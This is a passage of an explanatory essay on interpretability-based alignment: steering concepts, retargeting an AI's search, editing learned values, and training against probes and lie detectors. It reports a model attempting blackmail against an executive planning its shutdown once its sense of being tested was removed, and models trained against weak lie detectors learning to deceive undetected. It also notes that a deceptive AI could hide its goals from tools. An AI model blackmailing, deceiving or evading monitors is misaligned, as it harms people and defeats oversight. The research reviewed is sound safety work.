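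This is strong evidence that some readable concepts take part in a model's reasoning. It also shows that one successful test is not enough to establish that a model uses a concept in every task. The care home's AI might use its representation of harm to answer inspectors' questions but draw up the rota without using it.

The method gives directions only for concepts that a single token can name, and it doesn't show how concepts combine. If "harm" and "resident" are both active, the AI could be predicting harm, worrying about it or planning it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on an openly available model, according to the introduction to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

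### What a model says, believes and aims at

Steering could change a model's wording, its estimate of the facts, or its goal, and the same output may be consistent with all three. If the care home's AI reports fewer injuries after steering, the steering might have made it avoid the word "injury", conclude that fewer residents were hurt, or try to make the home look good.

Steering with a direction for "unknown" seems mostly to have changed what models said, without making them better at finding the answer. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models while asking them factual questions. Steering raised the rate at which a model declined to answer by 18 to 44 percentage points when it had been guessing inconsistently, but by only 2 to 5 points when it had been consistently wrong. On questions the models had sometimes answered correctly, steering corrected between 3% and 11% of wrong answers, and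 random directions did about as well.

Exchanging "spider" for "ant" is closer to changing what the model takes to be true, because the model then calculated with the new animal. Gurnee and colleagues also tried a similar intervention when the model had to decide how to act. Sonnet played an assistant that discovered an executive's affair and learned that he planned to shut it down. Without the intervention, the model wrote that it was in a test in 71% of runs, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the model wrote that it was in a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 runs.

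The most natural explanation is that the model stopped treating the situation as fake and acted on aims it already had. Someone who saw only the blackmail might have concluded that steering gave the model a new aim. The experiment doesn't fully rule that out, because removing more than two dozen directions could also have affected other concepts.

Choices leave beliefs and aims mixed in a way that simple arithmetic can show. Suppose the care home's AI will pay up to £400 for night checks because it expects them to prevent two falls and treats each as worth £200. After steering, it will pay up to £800. It may now expect the checks to prevent four falls, since

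$$4 \times £200 = £800$$

or it may still expect two but treat each as worth £400. The staff can't tell which from the £800.

An experiment could distinguish the possibilities by steering the AI the same way on several tasks. One task is to report what happened last night. Another is to forecast, without mentioning injury, something that depends on whether a resident was hurt, such as how far she will walk tomorrow. In a third, the experimenters tell the AI exactly how many falls each plan will prevent and what the plan will cost, then check that the AI has accepted the figures.

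| What steering changes | Report on last night | Forecast of walking | Choice with stated outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI says | Changes | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| What it takes to be the case | Changes | Changes | Stays the same |
| What it aims at | May change | Stays the same | Changes |

The experimenters would have to reward accurate forecasts, or an AI with a new aim might have reason to falsify them. They would also have to vary which plan prevents more falls. If the steered AI favoured night checks even when a different plan was safer, steering would have changed its attitude to night checks rather than to falls. Steering with random directions at the same $K$ would show whether any disturbance had similar effects. A real result might combine all three changes.

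### Steering towards honesty or away from harm

If adding an "honesty" direction makes an AI admit more mistakes, the direction can affect admissions, but it may represent confessing rather than honesty. To check, researchers could add the direction when the AI has made no mistake and see whether it confesses anyway. They could also train the AI to believe something false before adding the direction. An honest AI should state its false belief, whereas an AI steered towards what people consider true might contradict it.

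Removing a concept can provide better evidence than adding one, because adding a concept strongly may produce effects that the model would never produce by itself. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write about ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They tested it without interruptions, asking for progress reports from an agent that had invented a software bug. Its average score fell from 0.25 before the training to 0.07 after, on a scale where 1 is the most dishonest.

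Concepts such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more active during the task. When the researchers removed 176 related directions, the score rose to 0.22, while removing the same directions from the original model left that model's score at 0.25. The trained model was therefore using some of those concepts to produce its more honest reports. On another test, the training reduced a deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing related concepts raised it only to 0.23. These results are some of the best evidence that a concept of honesty can guide behaviour. But the model may have learned either to tell the truth or to write what an ethical assistant would write, and these could lead to different reports when a falsehood sounds more ethical.

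Another problem with steering "away from harm" is that subtracting a concept can make an AI overlook what the concept represents. Suppose the care home's AI estimates how much harm each resident is suffering and calls a doctor if the estimate is above 6. Subtracting 3 along the "harm" direction lowers one resident's estimate from 8 to 5, so the AI doesn't call. Adding 3 to every estimate would produce more calls, but only by making every resident seem worse off.

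Nor does a constant push necessarily change how much harm counts when the AI compares plans. Suppose it ranks them by

$$\text{score} = \text{savings} - c \times \text{harm}$$

where $c$ is the weight it gives to harm. One plan saves 4 and causes a harm of 5, while another saves 10 and causes a harm of 10. If $c$ is 1, the scores are −1 and 0, so the AI chooses the more harmful plan. Subtracting 3 from both harm estimates raises the scores to 2 and 3, and the AI makes the same choice. Raising $c$ to 2 changes the original scores to −6 and −10, so it chooses the safer plan. A real network need not rank plans so simply, but in this case the staff would have to change what the AI does with its estimate of harm. Steering the estimate, however accurately they had located it, would not be enough.

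## Proposals to make a located concept the system's goal

The care home's AI ranked plans by savings minus a weighted estimate of harm, and steering that estimate did not make it choose the safer plan. The staff would have to change how the AI uses the estimate. Two alignment researchers have proposed ways to do this by hand. Wentworth would edit the goal of an AI's planning process, and Steven Byrnes would edit the values an AI has learned to attach to its concepts.

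### Retargeting the search

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, observes that people who propose complicated alignment schemes often say their scheme would work much better with great interpretability tools. He argues that with such tools people could skip the schemes and set the AI's goal directly. His proposal, "Just Retarget the Search", has three steps.

1. Find the AI's internal concept for whatever people want it to aim at, such as human values or the user's intentions.

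2. Find the internal process that searches for plans.

3. Rewire that process, or set its input, so that it searches for plans that achieve the concept.

Wentworth assumes that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, which gives a reason to expect that the AI has a suitable concept. He also assumes that the AI contains a general-purpose search process that can work towards many different goals. This process needs to solve a broad range of problems, but not every possible one. In a follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, he gives the example of a route-finding algorithm, which accepts any start and end point on a map.

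The care home's AI had to choose between a plan that caused a harm of 5 and one that saved more but caused a harm of 10. Retargeting would replace its whole formula with

$$\text{score} = -\,\text{harm}$$

The plans then score −5 and −10, so the AI chooses the safer one, even if it gave little weight to harm before. But suppose a third plan discharges every resident, and the AI's concept covers only harm to people who live in the home. The third plan scores 0, and the AI chooses it because the staff succeeded in giving it a goal but chose the wrong one.

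Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a good objective. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the trained AI to pursue that objective rather than another one that led to similar behaviour in training. Wentworth claims that retargeting would eliminate the inner alignment problem, because people would set the goal directly instead of hoping that training had produced it. Outer alignment would remain unsolved, but he still counts this as progress because he thinks other schemes tend to move the hardest part of the problem around without removing it.

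One complication he expects is that the target will probably not be a single concept, so people will have to define it using the concepts the AI has. The old definition of humans as featherless bipeds shows the danger. If an AI had concepts of feathers and of walking on two legs but none of humans, people might tell it to keep at least one featherless biped alive, and a plucked chicken would satisfy the goal. People could add "not a chicken", but other exceptions would remain. The closer the AI's concepts are to human ones, the shorter and safer the definition can be.

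People would also have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it was only partly formed, or a misaligned AI might emerge first. They would need experiments to learn which targets are easy to express in the AI's concepts. Wentworth guesses that "user intention" is a more promising target than "human values".

He does not think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be fatal. Ideally, the target would fail gracefully, for instance by leaving the AI open to correction. The AI would also have to cope with changes in its own concepts. He offers the proposal as a baseline to compare other ideas against.

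One commenter pointed out that a deceptive AI would try to hide its goals from the tools. Another thought that people could run the tools almost continuously from the start of training to see a goal form before the AI could hide it, although this would be very expensive.

### Whether trained systems contain such a search

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah gave two reasons in the comments for preferring the complicated schemes. One is that they remain useful when the tools are weak. In debate, for example, two AIs argue against each other before a human judge. Even if the tools showed only which neurons were active, one AI could point out that its opponent seemed to be thinking about making pathogens. Retargeting can't use such partial information, because people must find both the concept and the search before they can edit anything.

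Wentworth agreed that this was an important point of disagreement. In his post he had argued that if the AI lacks natural abstractions, interpretability may fail altogether, and many of the other schemes would fail with it. Another commenter suggested that if tools could read the search's target but not change it, developers could retrain the AI with adjustments until they saw the right target. That makes retargeting somewhat less all-or-nothing, although developers would still need to recognise the right target.

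Shah's other reason is that he doubts trained AIs will contain a retargetable search at all. He considers this a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with little evidence for it. Search is also inefficient. An AI that can perform $10^{15}$ operations cannot compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work is deciding which plans to consider. If the care home's AI drafts ten rotas that all cut the night staff, retargeting will make it pick the least harmful of the ten but will not make it propose hiring anyone.

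Wentworth replied that searching does not have to mean guessing and checking. He and Shah both used the example of A*, a standard algorithm for finding routes, which ranks each partly explored route by

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

Here $g(n)$ is the distance travelled to reach point $n$, and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the distance still to go. A good estimate lets the algorithm ignore most routes. In a maze, the algorithm can estimate this distance by ignoring the walls and measuring the straight line to the goal. From the square (2, 3), a goal at (5, 7) is 5 squares away. If the goal moves to (2, 9), the same rule gives 6. This shortcut works for any destination, as long as the maze is a flat space. Wentworth expects trained AIs to have general methods of producing shortcuts like this, along with fixed shortcuts tailored to their environment but not to a particular goal.

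Shah then distinguished two designs. In one, the whole AI is a single search with a single goal. Nothing in training would keep such a search general, and training would fill it with shortcuts for that goal. In the other, the search is a tool that the rest of the AI uses to solve problems. People could redirect the tool, but the AI's aims would depend on whichever part chooses the problems the tool is given.

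The design Wentworth had in mind was closer to the second, except that the search itself sets many of the subgoals. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner may first look for a route to Sacramento or San Francisco, using the same method. A search that works this way has to accept many different goals, which is partly why he expects it to be retargetable. People would replace only the outermost goal, and the search would still choose its own subgoals.

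They also disagreed about whether an adult human could be retargeted. Shah doubted it, even with the ability to read and edit the person's brain. Wentworth thought it would basically work, because people already take on arbitrary jobs. Over a couple of years, one person he described had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, dealt with neighbours' complaints at a party and shipped books abroad by Christmas, among other jobs. But he conceded that most people run on habit most of the time. Someone whose search was fixed on one target would pursue it single-mindedly, quite unlike a normal human.

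Shah came to accept that a trained AI could have the design Wentworth described, and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. He still expected real systems to be more specialised, with search playing a minor part.

The comparison with people is more relevant now that the same language-model agent will plan a holiday or repair a program depending on what someone asks for. This supports the claim that trained systems can adopt many goals, but it is weaker evidence that they have an outermost goal that people could overwrite. Whatever leads the model to follow one instruction and refuse another may be spread across many habits, with no single place to edit.

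### Shortcuts that serve only one goal

Another commenter used the chess engine Stockfish to argue that the best systems will be hard to retarget. Stockfish combines search with specialised rules for judging whether a move is likely to win. If someone instead gave it a goal about how many pawns it has, those rules would no longer help. Neither would its table of solved endgames, which records how to win.

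The commenter expected shortcuts to multiply a system's speed rather than add to it, and compared sorting a list by random shuffling with using quicksort, an efficient method. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, so random shuffling needs about 3.6 million attempts on average, while quicksort needs about 24 comparisons. Even an AI with a perfect concept of human values would therefore have a lot to learn before it could estimate how its actions affect those values in the long run. In the meantime, it might lose to AIs that had kept their original goals.

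Defenders of the proposal replied that the most important AIs will be general, so they cannot rely as heavily on shortcuts for a single task. They also suggested that people with such powerful tools could retarget all the relevant AIs, which would then pursue human values inefficiently but well enough. The critic answered that a general intelligence can still be better at some tasks than others. Humans, for example, seem much better at climbing mountains than at playing Go. The critic also thought the inefficiency would matter even under moderate competition.

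An AI presumably loses more the further its new goal is from its old one. A care home AI that learned to save money would already be good at predicting falls and infections, which are expensive, and could use the same shortcuts to prevent them. It would have had little reason to learn what humiliates residents, because humiliating them doesn't cost the home money.

### Concepts too vague to serve as a goal

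An AI may also have the right concept in too vague a form. Critics of retargeting illustrate this with an 18th-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls because he is deciding whether to eat meat. A yes or no would mislead him, since "soul" only roughly picks out what he cares about. To help him, someone would first have to work out what that is, and it might be whether animals can suffer.

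A network learns a concept only as precisely as its training requires. For an AI that predicts costs, a concept of harm that lumps together injuries, pain and complaints may be good enough, because the three usually occur together. If researchers make this concept the goal, the AI may behave well at first. As it learns more, it will meet cases in which someone is in pain and nobody complains, and nothing in the researchers' change determines which part of the old concept the goal should follow. Better interpretability tools would not help, because they can find only the concept the network has learned.

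One suggested remedy is to retarget the AI at every training step and base its rewards on the intended target. The AI would then have a reason to learn the concept in more detail. But this works only if people can specify the target well enough to base rewards on it. The staff wanted to use the AI's own concept of harm because they could not observe all the harm.

### Moving the cheese inside a network

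Some researchers have tried to change the goals of small agents by hand. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a network of 3.5 million parameters that moves through mazes to reach cheese. Other researchers had trained it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

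Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner forked. Using three distances, they predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps. This suggests that the network responds to how close the cheese looks, not just to the length of each route.

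They then looked for the cheese in the network's activations. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers. The researchers inspected the grids and found 11 that tracked where the cheese was. To test whether the network used these channels, they replaced the numbers in them with those the network produced for another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

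Next, they set a single number in one channel to 5.5. The network often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step along the path to the chosen square:

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

Step probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, for instance, have a geometric mean of about 0.76. In 13 by 13 mazes with the cheese removed, editing one channel gave an average of 0.647 over all reachable squares, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Putting real cheese in the chosen square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. Squares far from the path to the top right corner were harder to target.

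Mini and colleagues describe this as retargeting the network, and it shows that a small edit to a located concept can redirect an agent. But the edited channels represent where the cheese is, so the edit is more like giving the network a false belief about the cheese's location than giving it a new goal. Retargeting in Wentworth's sense would mean making the network look for something other than cheese. The edits also left its tendency to head for the corner in place, and the edited network sometimes did not go to the chosen square, just as the original sometimes did not go to the cheese.

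### Goals stored in weights

*Searching for Goals* describes an experiment directly inspired by Wentworth's proposal. The researchers trained an agent of about 5 million parameters to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game in which players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. They hoped a game with so many tasks would encourage the agent to plan far ahead and switch between goals.

The researchers first trained linear probes to predict from the activations which goal the agent was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained on the agent's raw observations, because a player's surroundings and inventory often make the next task obvious. Using the probes' directions as steering vectors did not make the agent pursue other goals. The first probes' accuracy alone would have suggested that the researchers had found the agent's goals.

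They had more success with the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps with different rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, while discouraging large changes to the weights. They then transferred the weights that had changed most to the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for it to match the fully retrained copy on the new task.

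The researchers concluded that the agent has reflexes for particular goals, which people can strengthen or weaken, but no long-term planning that people could direct toward a goal of their choice. The transferred weights may only make the agent quicker to attack any cow it sees. Each goal also seems to have its own set of weights, so there is no single place to write a new goal.

The method also requires a reward for the new goal, because the researchers could find the relevant weights only by training with that reward. Such a reward is easy to specify when the goal is dead cows. But if care home staff could accurately reward an AI for preventing harm, they would have little need to find its concept of harm.

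These results fit Shah's expectation that trained systems rely mostly on specialised habits, but the agent was small. According to *Searching for Goals*, earlier studies of a different game-playing agent found that it had learned to plan many moves ahead by bidirectional search, which works forwards from the present situation and backwards from the goal. Nobody had built this search into the network. The agent's game offered no alternative goals, so it could not be used to test retargeting. The researchers suggest that agents based on language models might be easier to redirect, because their training text covers almost any goal people might choose. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in Claude Sonnet's activations changed what the model reasoned about, but not its goal.

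### Giving a concept a high value

Byrnes's 2023 plan is for a type of AI that nobody has built yet. He expects that someone will eventually discover how the human brain learns and build an AI that learns similarly. In *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2025), he classes such an AI as a form of model-based reinforcement learning. It would have a world model and a learned value function that estimates how good each thought or plan is. He guesses that language models will stop improving before they reach its level.

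He begins with a person who hears the coolest person they know say that the moon is wonderful. The person may start gazing at the moon, collecting moon-themed cards and opposing any villain who wants to blow it up. In Byrnes's simplified model, a thought is made up of concepts, and its value is a weighted average of theirs:

$$V(\text{thought}) = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the value of concept $i$ and $w_i$ is its share of the thought. Suppose the thought of hanging up a moon poster is 50% moon, 30% poster and 20% white circle. If "poster" has a value of 1 and the others 0, the thought is worth 0.3. Raising the value of "moon" to 10 makes the thought worth 5.3 and also makes every other thought about the moon more attractive.

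Programmers could do the same to an AI with the concept of human flourishing. They would let the AI learn about the world until it had the concept, find the matching activations, and edit the value function to give them an extremely high value. To be safe, they might set the value of everything else to zero. Unlike in Wentworth's proposal, they would not have to look for a hidden search process, because the value function is a known part of the design.

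Byrnes says he does not know what the AI would then do. He describes the concept as a bundle of associations that is not very coherent, and thinks it only plausible that an AI with it as a goal would do things he would consider good. He aims for a future much better than the present, not the best one possible.

The plan could go wrong because the formula rewards thoughts that contain the concept, whatever their effects. Suppose "human flourishing" has a value of 100 and everything else 0. The thought of printing leaflets about human flourishing might be 60% flourishing, giving it a value of 60. The thought of repairing a lift so that residents can reach the garden might be mostly about cables and motors and only 10% flourishing, giving it a value of 10. An AI that reasoned only in this way would print the leaflets. Byrnes would rely on the AI's planning to connect a dull task with the good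 it does, and he expects the AI to learn to value useful steps for their own sake.

An AI that valued only flourishing might neglect to recharge its batteries, so it needs to place some value on recharging too. But the design doesn't separate means from ends, so after reflection the AI might decide to pursue the means as ends in themselves. Byrnes hopes the AI would continue to value flourishing much more than anything else.

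He is less worried that the AI would alter itself to believe that everyone was flourishing, because it would first have to plan the change and would judge that plan by its current values. Someone who loves the moon would not choose to be fooled into thinking that a paper circle on the ceiling was the moon. This argument assumes that the value function actually responds to flourishing.

### Flourishing or the words for it

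Byrnes suggests that programmers might find the concept by recording which activations occur when the AI watches a video in which somebody says "human flourishing". He notes that these activations might instead represent a person saying the words, or a person saying them in a video. An AI that valued people saying the words could fill the world with recordings.

He proposes doing more interpretability work before making the edit, such as studying when the neurons are active and what they connect to. He adds that the AI must understand that the real world is real and that videos are not, which might require some training with a robot body. These checks should rule out the crudest mistakes, but they would be less reliable for distinguishing flourishing from what people generally describe as flourishing.

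Byrnes also chooses his target partly by whether it can be located. Some researchers would like an AI to aim at what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. Byrnes objects that he could not tell whether a situation matched that description, so he doubts that an AI could either. He wants a single concept with a fairly direct connection to recognisable scenes.

Another candidate is the AI's own concept of being sincerely helpful and open to correction. Without very good tools, people would have to observe the AI while it was being sincerely helpful to find the activations for this concept. It would act the same way if it were pretending, so they might find the activations for pretence and assign those a high value instead. The concept of human flourishing avoids this problem because an AI can form it just by observing people.

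The edit is also difficult to time, because the AI has to understand flourishing before anyone can edit the value it assigns to that concept, but must not yet be willing and able to deceive its programmers or copy itself elsewhere. Byrnes hopes the AI would gain this understanding long before it becomes dangerous, and suggests keeping it isolated in the meantime.

### Targets that people can install

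Byrnes has become more doubtful about the plan. In December 2025 he wrote that it had severe problems, which might or might not be solvable. He particularly disliked how it conflicts with an AI that keeps learning and has to extend its concepts to new situations. It also unnerved him that the AI's motives would be unlike those of any agent that has ever existed, which leaves people no experience to draw on for predicting its behaviour.

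By 2026, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he was much more pessimistic about this approach than about his main alternative. He had ideas for making an AI relentlessly pursue a target, but only if the target was more or less a single concept, concrete, easy to check immediately, or related to people's feelings. He didn't know how to install a goal as complicated as what an idealised version of humanity would want.

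Goals that are easy to install may be bad ones to pursue relentlessly. For example, people might ask an AI for a plan to make superintelligence safe, and give it the goal of pleasing them with its answer. It would then try to convince them that the plan was sound, whether or not it was. If its goal were to please them in the long run, it would have a reason to take control and manipulate them. Locating the concept "pleased" perfectly in the AI's activations would not solve this problem.

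Byrnes now prefers to design the reward that shapes an AI's values as it learns, using human social instincts as a model. One part of the reward would be positive when the AI thought someone was happy and negative when it thought they were suffering. He expects that this part alone would produce an AI that would strap everyone to tables and drug them into bliss. Another part would depend on how people felt about the AI. He thinks this kind of reward leads humans to take pride in being honest and to respect what others want. He considers the approach a rough idea that may well fail.

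This plan would still require finding concepts inside the AI. To calculate the reward, the program must detect when the AI is thinking about a person's happiness, and Byrnes leans towards using interpretability for this. If the direction it used tracked smiles rather than happiness, the problem would be less obvious than in his earlier plan, because nobody would be writing that direction in as the goal. But the AI would earn reward whenever it thought about people smiling, and over time its values would form around that.

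## What happens when a system optimises for a concept's activation

Wentworth's and Byrnes's proposals would both have the AI, or its training process, optimise for a read-out of the AI's concepts. A read-out can be good enough for observing an AI and still fail in this role. If the care home's staff use a harm probe to decide which reports to check, each mistake leads to a wasted check or a missed case. If the AI uses the same probe to pick the best-scoring plan out of thousands, it is more likely to pick a plan if the probe underestimates that plan's harm.

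### What a high score is worth

Suppose a probe scores each plan for how well it protects residents. The score $U$ is the sum of two parts:

$$U = V + X$$

Here $V$ is the plan's real value and $X$ is the probe's error. Suppose $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$.

If a plan has a score of $u$ and a value of $v$, its error must be $u - v$. Among plans with that score, the probability of each value is therefore proportional to

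$$\exp\left(-\frac{v^2}{2\sigma_V^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{(u-v)^2}{2\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

This is another bell curve in $v$, so its mean is at its peak. At the peak the slope of the exponent is zero, which gives $v/\sigma_V^2 = (u-v)/\sigma_X^2$. Solving for $v$ gives the expected value:

$$E[V \mid U=u] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}\,u$$

If the true value and the probe's error both have a variance of 1, a plan that scores 4 has an expected value of 2, because on average half of the score is error. With a more accurate probe that has an error variance of 0.25, the same plan score gives an expected value of 4 × 1/1.25 = 3.2.

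Searching through more plans still improves the AI's choice in this case, although it also widens the gap between score and value. With both variances at 1, the best-scoring of 10 random plans averages a score of about 2.2 and a value of about 1.1. The best-scoring of 1,000 averages about 4.6 and 2.3. Someone who knew the two variances could correct for the gap by halving every score, which would leave the ranking of the plans unchanged.

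### Errors with heavy tails

This reassuring result depends on how the errors are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, where the chance of an error larger than $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Very large errors are then rare but much more common than under a normal distribution.

For example, suppose value is still normally distributed, but the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$ for every $x$ above 1. One plan in 1,000 then has an error above 10, while only about one in $10^{23}$ has a value above 10. Moderate mixtures are also unlikely, since an error above 10 is about 250 times as common as a value above 3 combined with an error above 7. So almost every plan that scores above 10 has an ordinary value and a huge error.

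| Lowest score accepted | Expected value, normal error | Expected value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

With heavy-tailed errors, modest selection improves the plans, but stronger selection undoes the improvement. Kwa and colleagues prove that this happens whenever value and error are independent and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value. As the required score rises, the expected value of the selected plans returns to the average over all plans. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the principle that measures stop being reliable once people treat them as targets.

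Developers often try to limit such damage during training by penalising a model for moving far from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. This penalty can fail when the errors have heavy tails. In the example, an error above 10,000 occurs once in $10^{12}$ plans. If the model changed to produce such errors once in 1,000 plans, its average score would rise by at least 10 with no gain in value, yet the divergence would be only about 0.02. If the errors were normally distributed with a variance of 1, the same change would produce a divergence of about 50,000, so the penalty would prevent it.

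Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two openly available reward models, which are networks that predict how much people will like a response. They scored tens of thousands of random or model-written texts, and also searched for texts with unusually high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, although one set was ambiguous. They did not test probes, but many probes output a probability, which can't exceed 1, and a bounded score rules out this kind of failure.

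A bounded score can still mislead. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is excellent, and a probe assigns a probability above 0.99 to every excellent plan but also to one bad plan in 1,000. About 10 of every 11 plans with top scores are then bad, and the scores cannot distinguish them from the excellent one.

The assumption that value and error are independent is also doubtful. Gao and colleagues had earlier found that training hard against a reward model eventually made responses worse, which should not happen if errors are independent and light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depended on the value. In their example, the error averages zero at every level of value, so a test for bias would not detect the problem. The score is exact for very good and very bad plans, but has a normal error with a variance of 4 for ordinary plans, those with values between −1 and 1. An ordinary plan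 then has a few chances in a million of an error above 9, far more than the chance that a plan is really worth 10. Nearly all the highest scores therefore go to ordinary plans, so the expected value of the selected plans can't rise above 1 however strict the selection.

In the care home, a probe that works as a human simulator would be most wrong about plans that hide harm from the staff, and a search for high-scoring plans would favour those plans.

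### Choosing, training and planning

People can use a probe to choose among a model's answers without changing the model. In a method called best-of-n, they have the model write, say, 32 answers and keep the one with the highest probe score. This puts limited pressure on the probe, because the method can only select mistakes that the model already makes fairly often. If the model writes a particular misleading answer once in a million attempts, that answer will appear in only about one of every 31,000 batches.

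Training on the score applies stronger pressure. After each batch, it adjusts the model's weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more common, so it can gradually turn a rare mistake into the model's usual behaviour.

Training also differs from best-of-n because it changes the model's weights, which determine both what the model writes and the activations that the probe measures. When a probe's honesty score rises during training, the model may have become more honest, or its activations may have changed while its honesty stayed the same. Training can therefore make a previously accurate read-out uninformative. A reward based on a person's opinion of the text doesn't have this weakness, because training the model doesn't change the person's judgement.

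An AI that plans how to raise the probe's score can use its knowledge of the world and of the probe to work out errors in the probe that nobody has ever seen. Training can reinforce an error only after it has come up.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, makes a similar distinction for any model that helps to oversee another. The overseen system is more likely to exploit the helper if the helper supplies its training signal, or if the overseen system understands its own situation. Exploitation is less likely if the overseen system's goal has little to do with the helper's output, as when an interpretability tool only inspects the system's internals. The risk also grows with the overseen system's abilities and computing power.

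### Rewarding a model for a probe's reading

Two recent experiments used internal read-outs as a training signal, and the models became more accurate or more honest, at least under some conditions. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to make up fewer facts. Checking every claim in a long answer is expensive, so they had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check a sample of claims using web search. They then trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict Gemini's verdicts.

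One probe finds factual claims in Gemma's answer, and another estimates whether each claim is made up. When the second probe flags a claim, the system prompts Gemma to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes score how well Gemma retracts or corrects the claim. The reward is this score multiplied by the original Gemma's ratings of whether the response is readable and on topic. This stops the model from getting a high reward for text that scores well on the probes but is useless to a reader.

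The researchers ran the text written by the model in training through a frozen copy of the original Gemma and calculated the reward from that copy's activations. Training could therefore change the text but not the network that the probe measured.

After 360 training steps, the whole system produced 58% fewer made-up claims than the original Gemma when it chose the best of 32 attempts at each retraction or correction. Of the 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model making up less in its first draft, and 13 from successful retractions and corrections. The other 35 came from leaving the corrections in the answer while Gemma was still writing it, which seems to have made the rest of the answer more careful. The original Gemma produced roughly 30% fewer made-up claims when it received the same warnings and its own corrections were left in the text. Much of the benefit therefore came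 from using the probes to monitor Gemma rather than training on their scores.

The model's improvement did not come from making fewer claims. Without corrections in the text, its answers contained an average of 63.4 checkable claims, compared with 63.6 for the original, and its results on standard tests were similar. The probes were also useful without training the model. When the original Gemma wrote 256 possible responses to each flagged claim, choosing among them by probe gave a successful response nearly 15 percentage points more often than choosing by Gemma's own written ratings. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about quality that was missing from those ratings.

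These results are encouraging, but Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and judged the final answers. A probe that tracked what Gemini would accept after a web search would do as well in this experiment as one that tracked the truth. Prasad and colleagues checked many of Gemini's verdicts by hand, which reduces this worry for facts that people can look up, but such checks would be harder for harm that nobody noticed. They also say that the frozen copy might no longer be enough protection if training continued longer.

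### Lie detectors in preference learning

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) created a setting in which training rewards lies that go unnoticed. Their dataset has about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply admits the fault, and the deceptive one denies it.

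They trained a linear probe to detect the lies, using correct labels for 5% of the examples, and then used it to help label the rest. The simulated labellers imitate people who like pleasant answers and can't spot deception without help. They preferred a lie to the truth about 73% of the time if the probe missed it, but rarely if it was caught. The most rewarding reply was therefore a lie that the probe missed.

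The researchers trained Llama models on the labels with two methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on the fixed pairs of replies. With GRPO, the model writes several replies of its own, and a reward model trained on the same labels scores them. GRPO therefore lets the model try replies outside the fixed pairs, and reinforces whatever scores highly.

| Training method | Lies the probe caught during labelling | Lies in the trained model's replies |
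|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the models became honest when the probe caught more than about 90% of lies, but most of their replies were deceptive when it caught less than about 70%. DPO kept the rate of deception below 25% for realistic probes. Even with a probe that caught only about 68% of lies, GRPO produced almost no deception if the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model was strong enough.

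Cundy and Gleave recommend using lie detectors in this way only if they catch over 90% of relevant lies, and with training methods that limit exploration and a strong penalty tied to an honest model. They also recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the detector used in training. The 90% threshold is demanding, since Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probe caught only 73.2% of lies, though it was tested on lies unlike those it was trained on.

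The exact thresholds may not apply in other settings. The experiment covered one dataset, in which a lie always contradicted something in the prompt, and the probe's training examples resembled the test examples. The models had also learned to be honest before the experiment began. Larger models might learn from fewer examples which lies go unnoticed, and developers of reasoning models often use weaker KL penalties than the ones that worked here.

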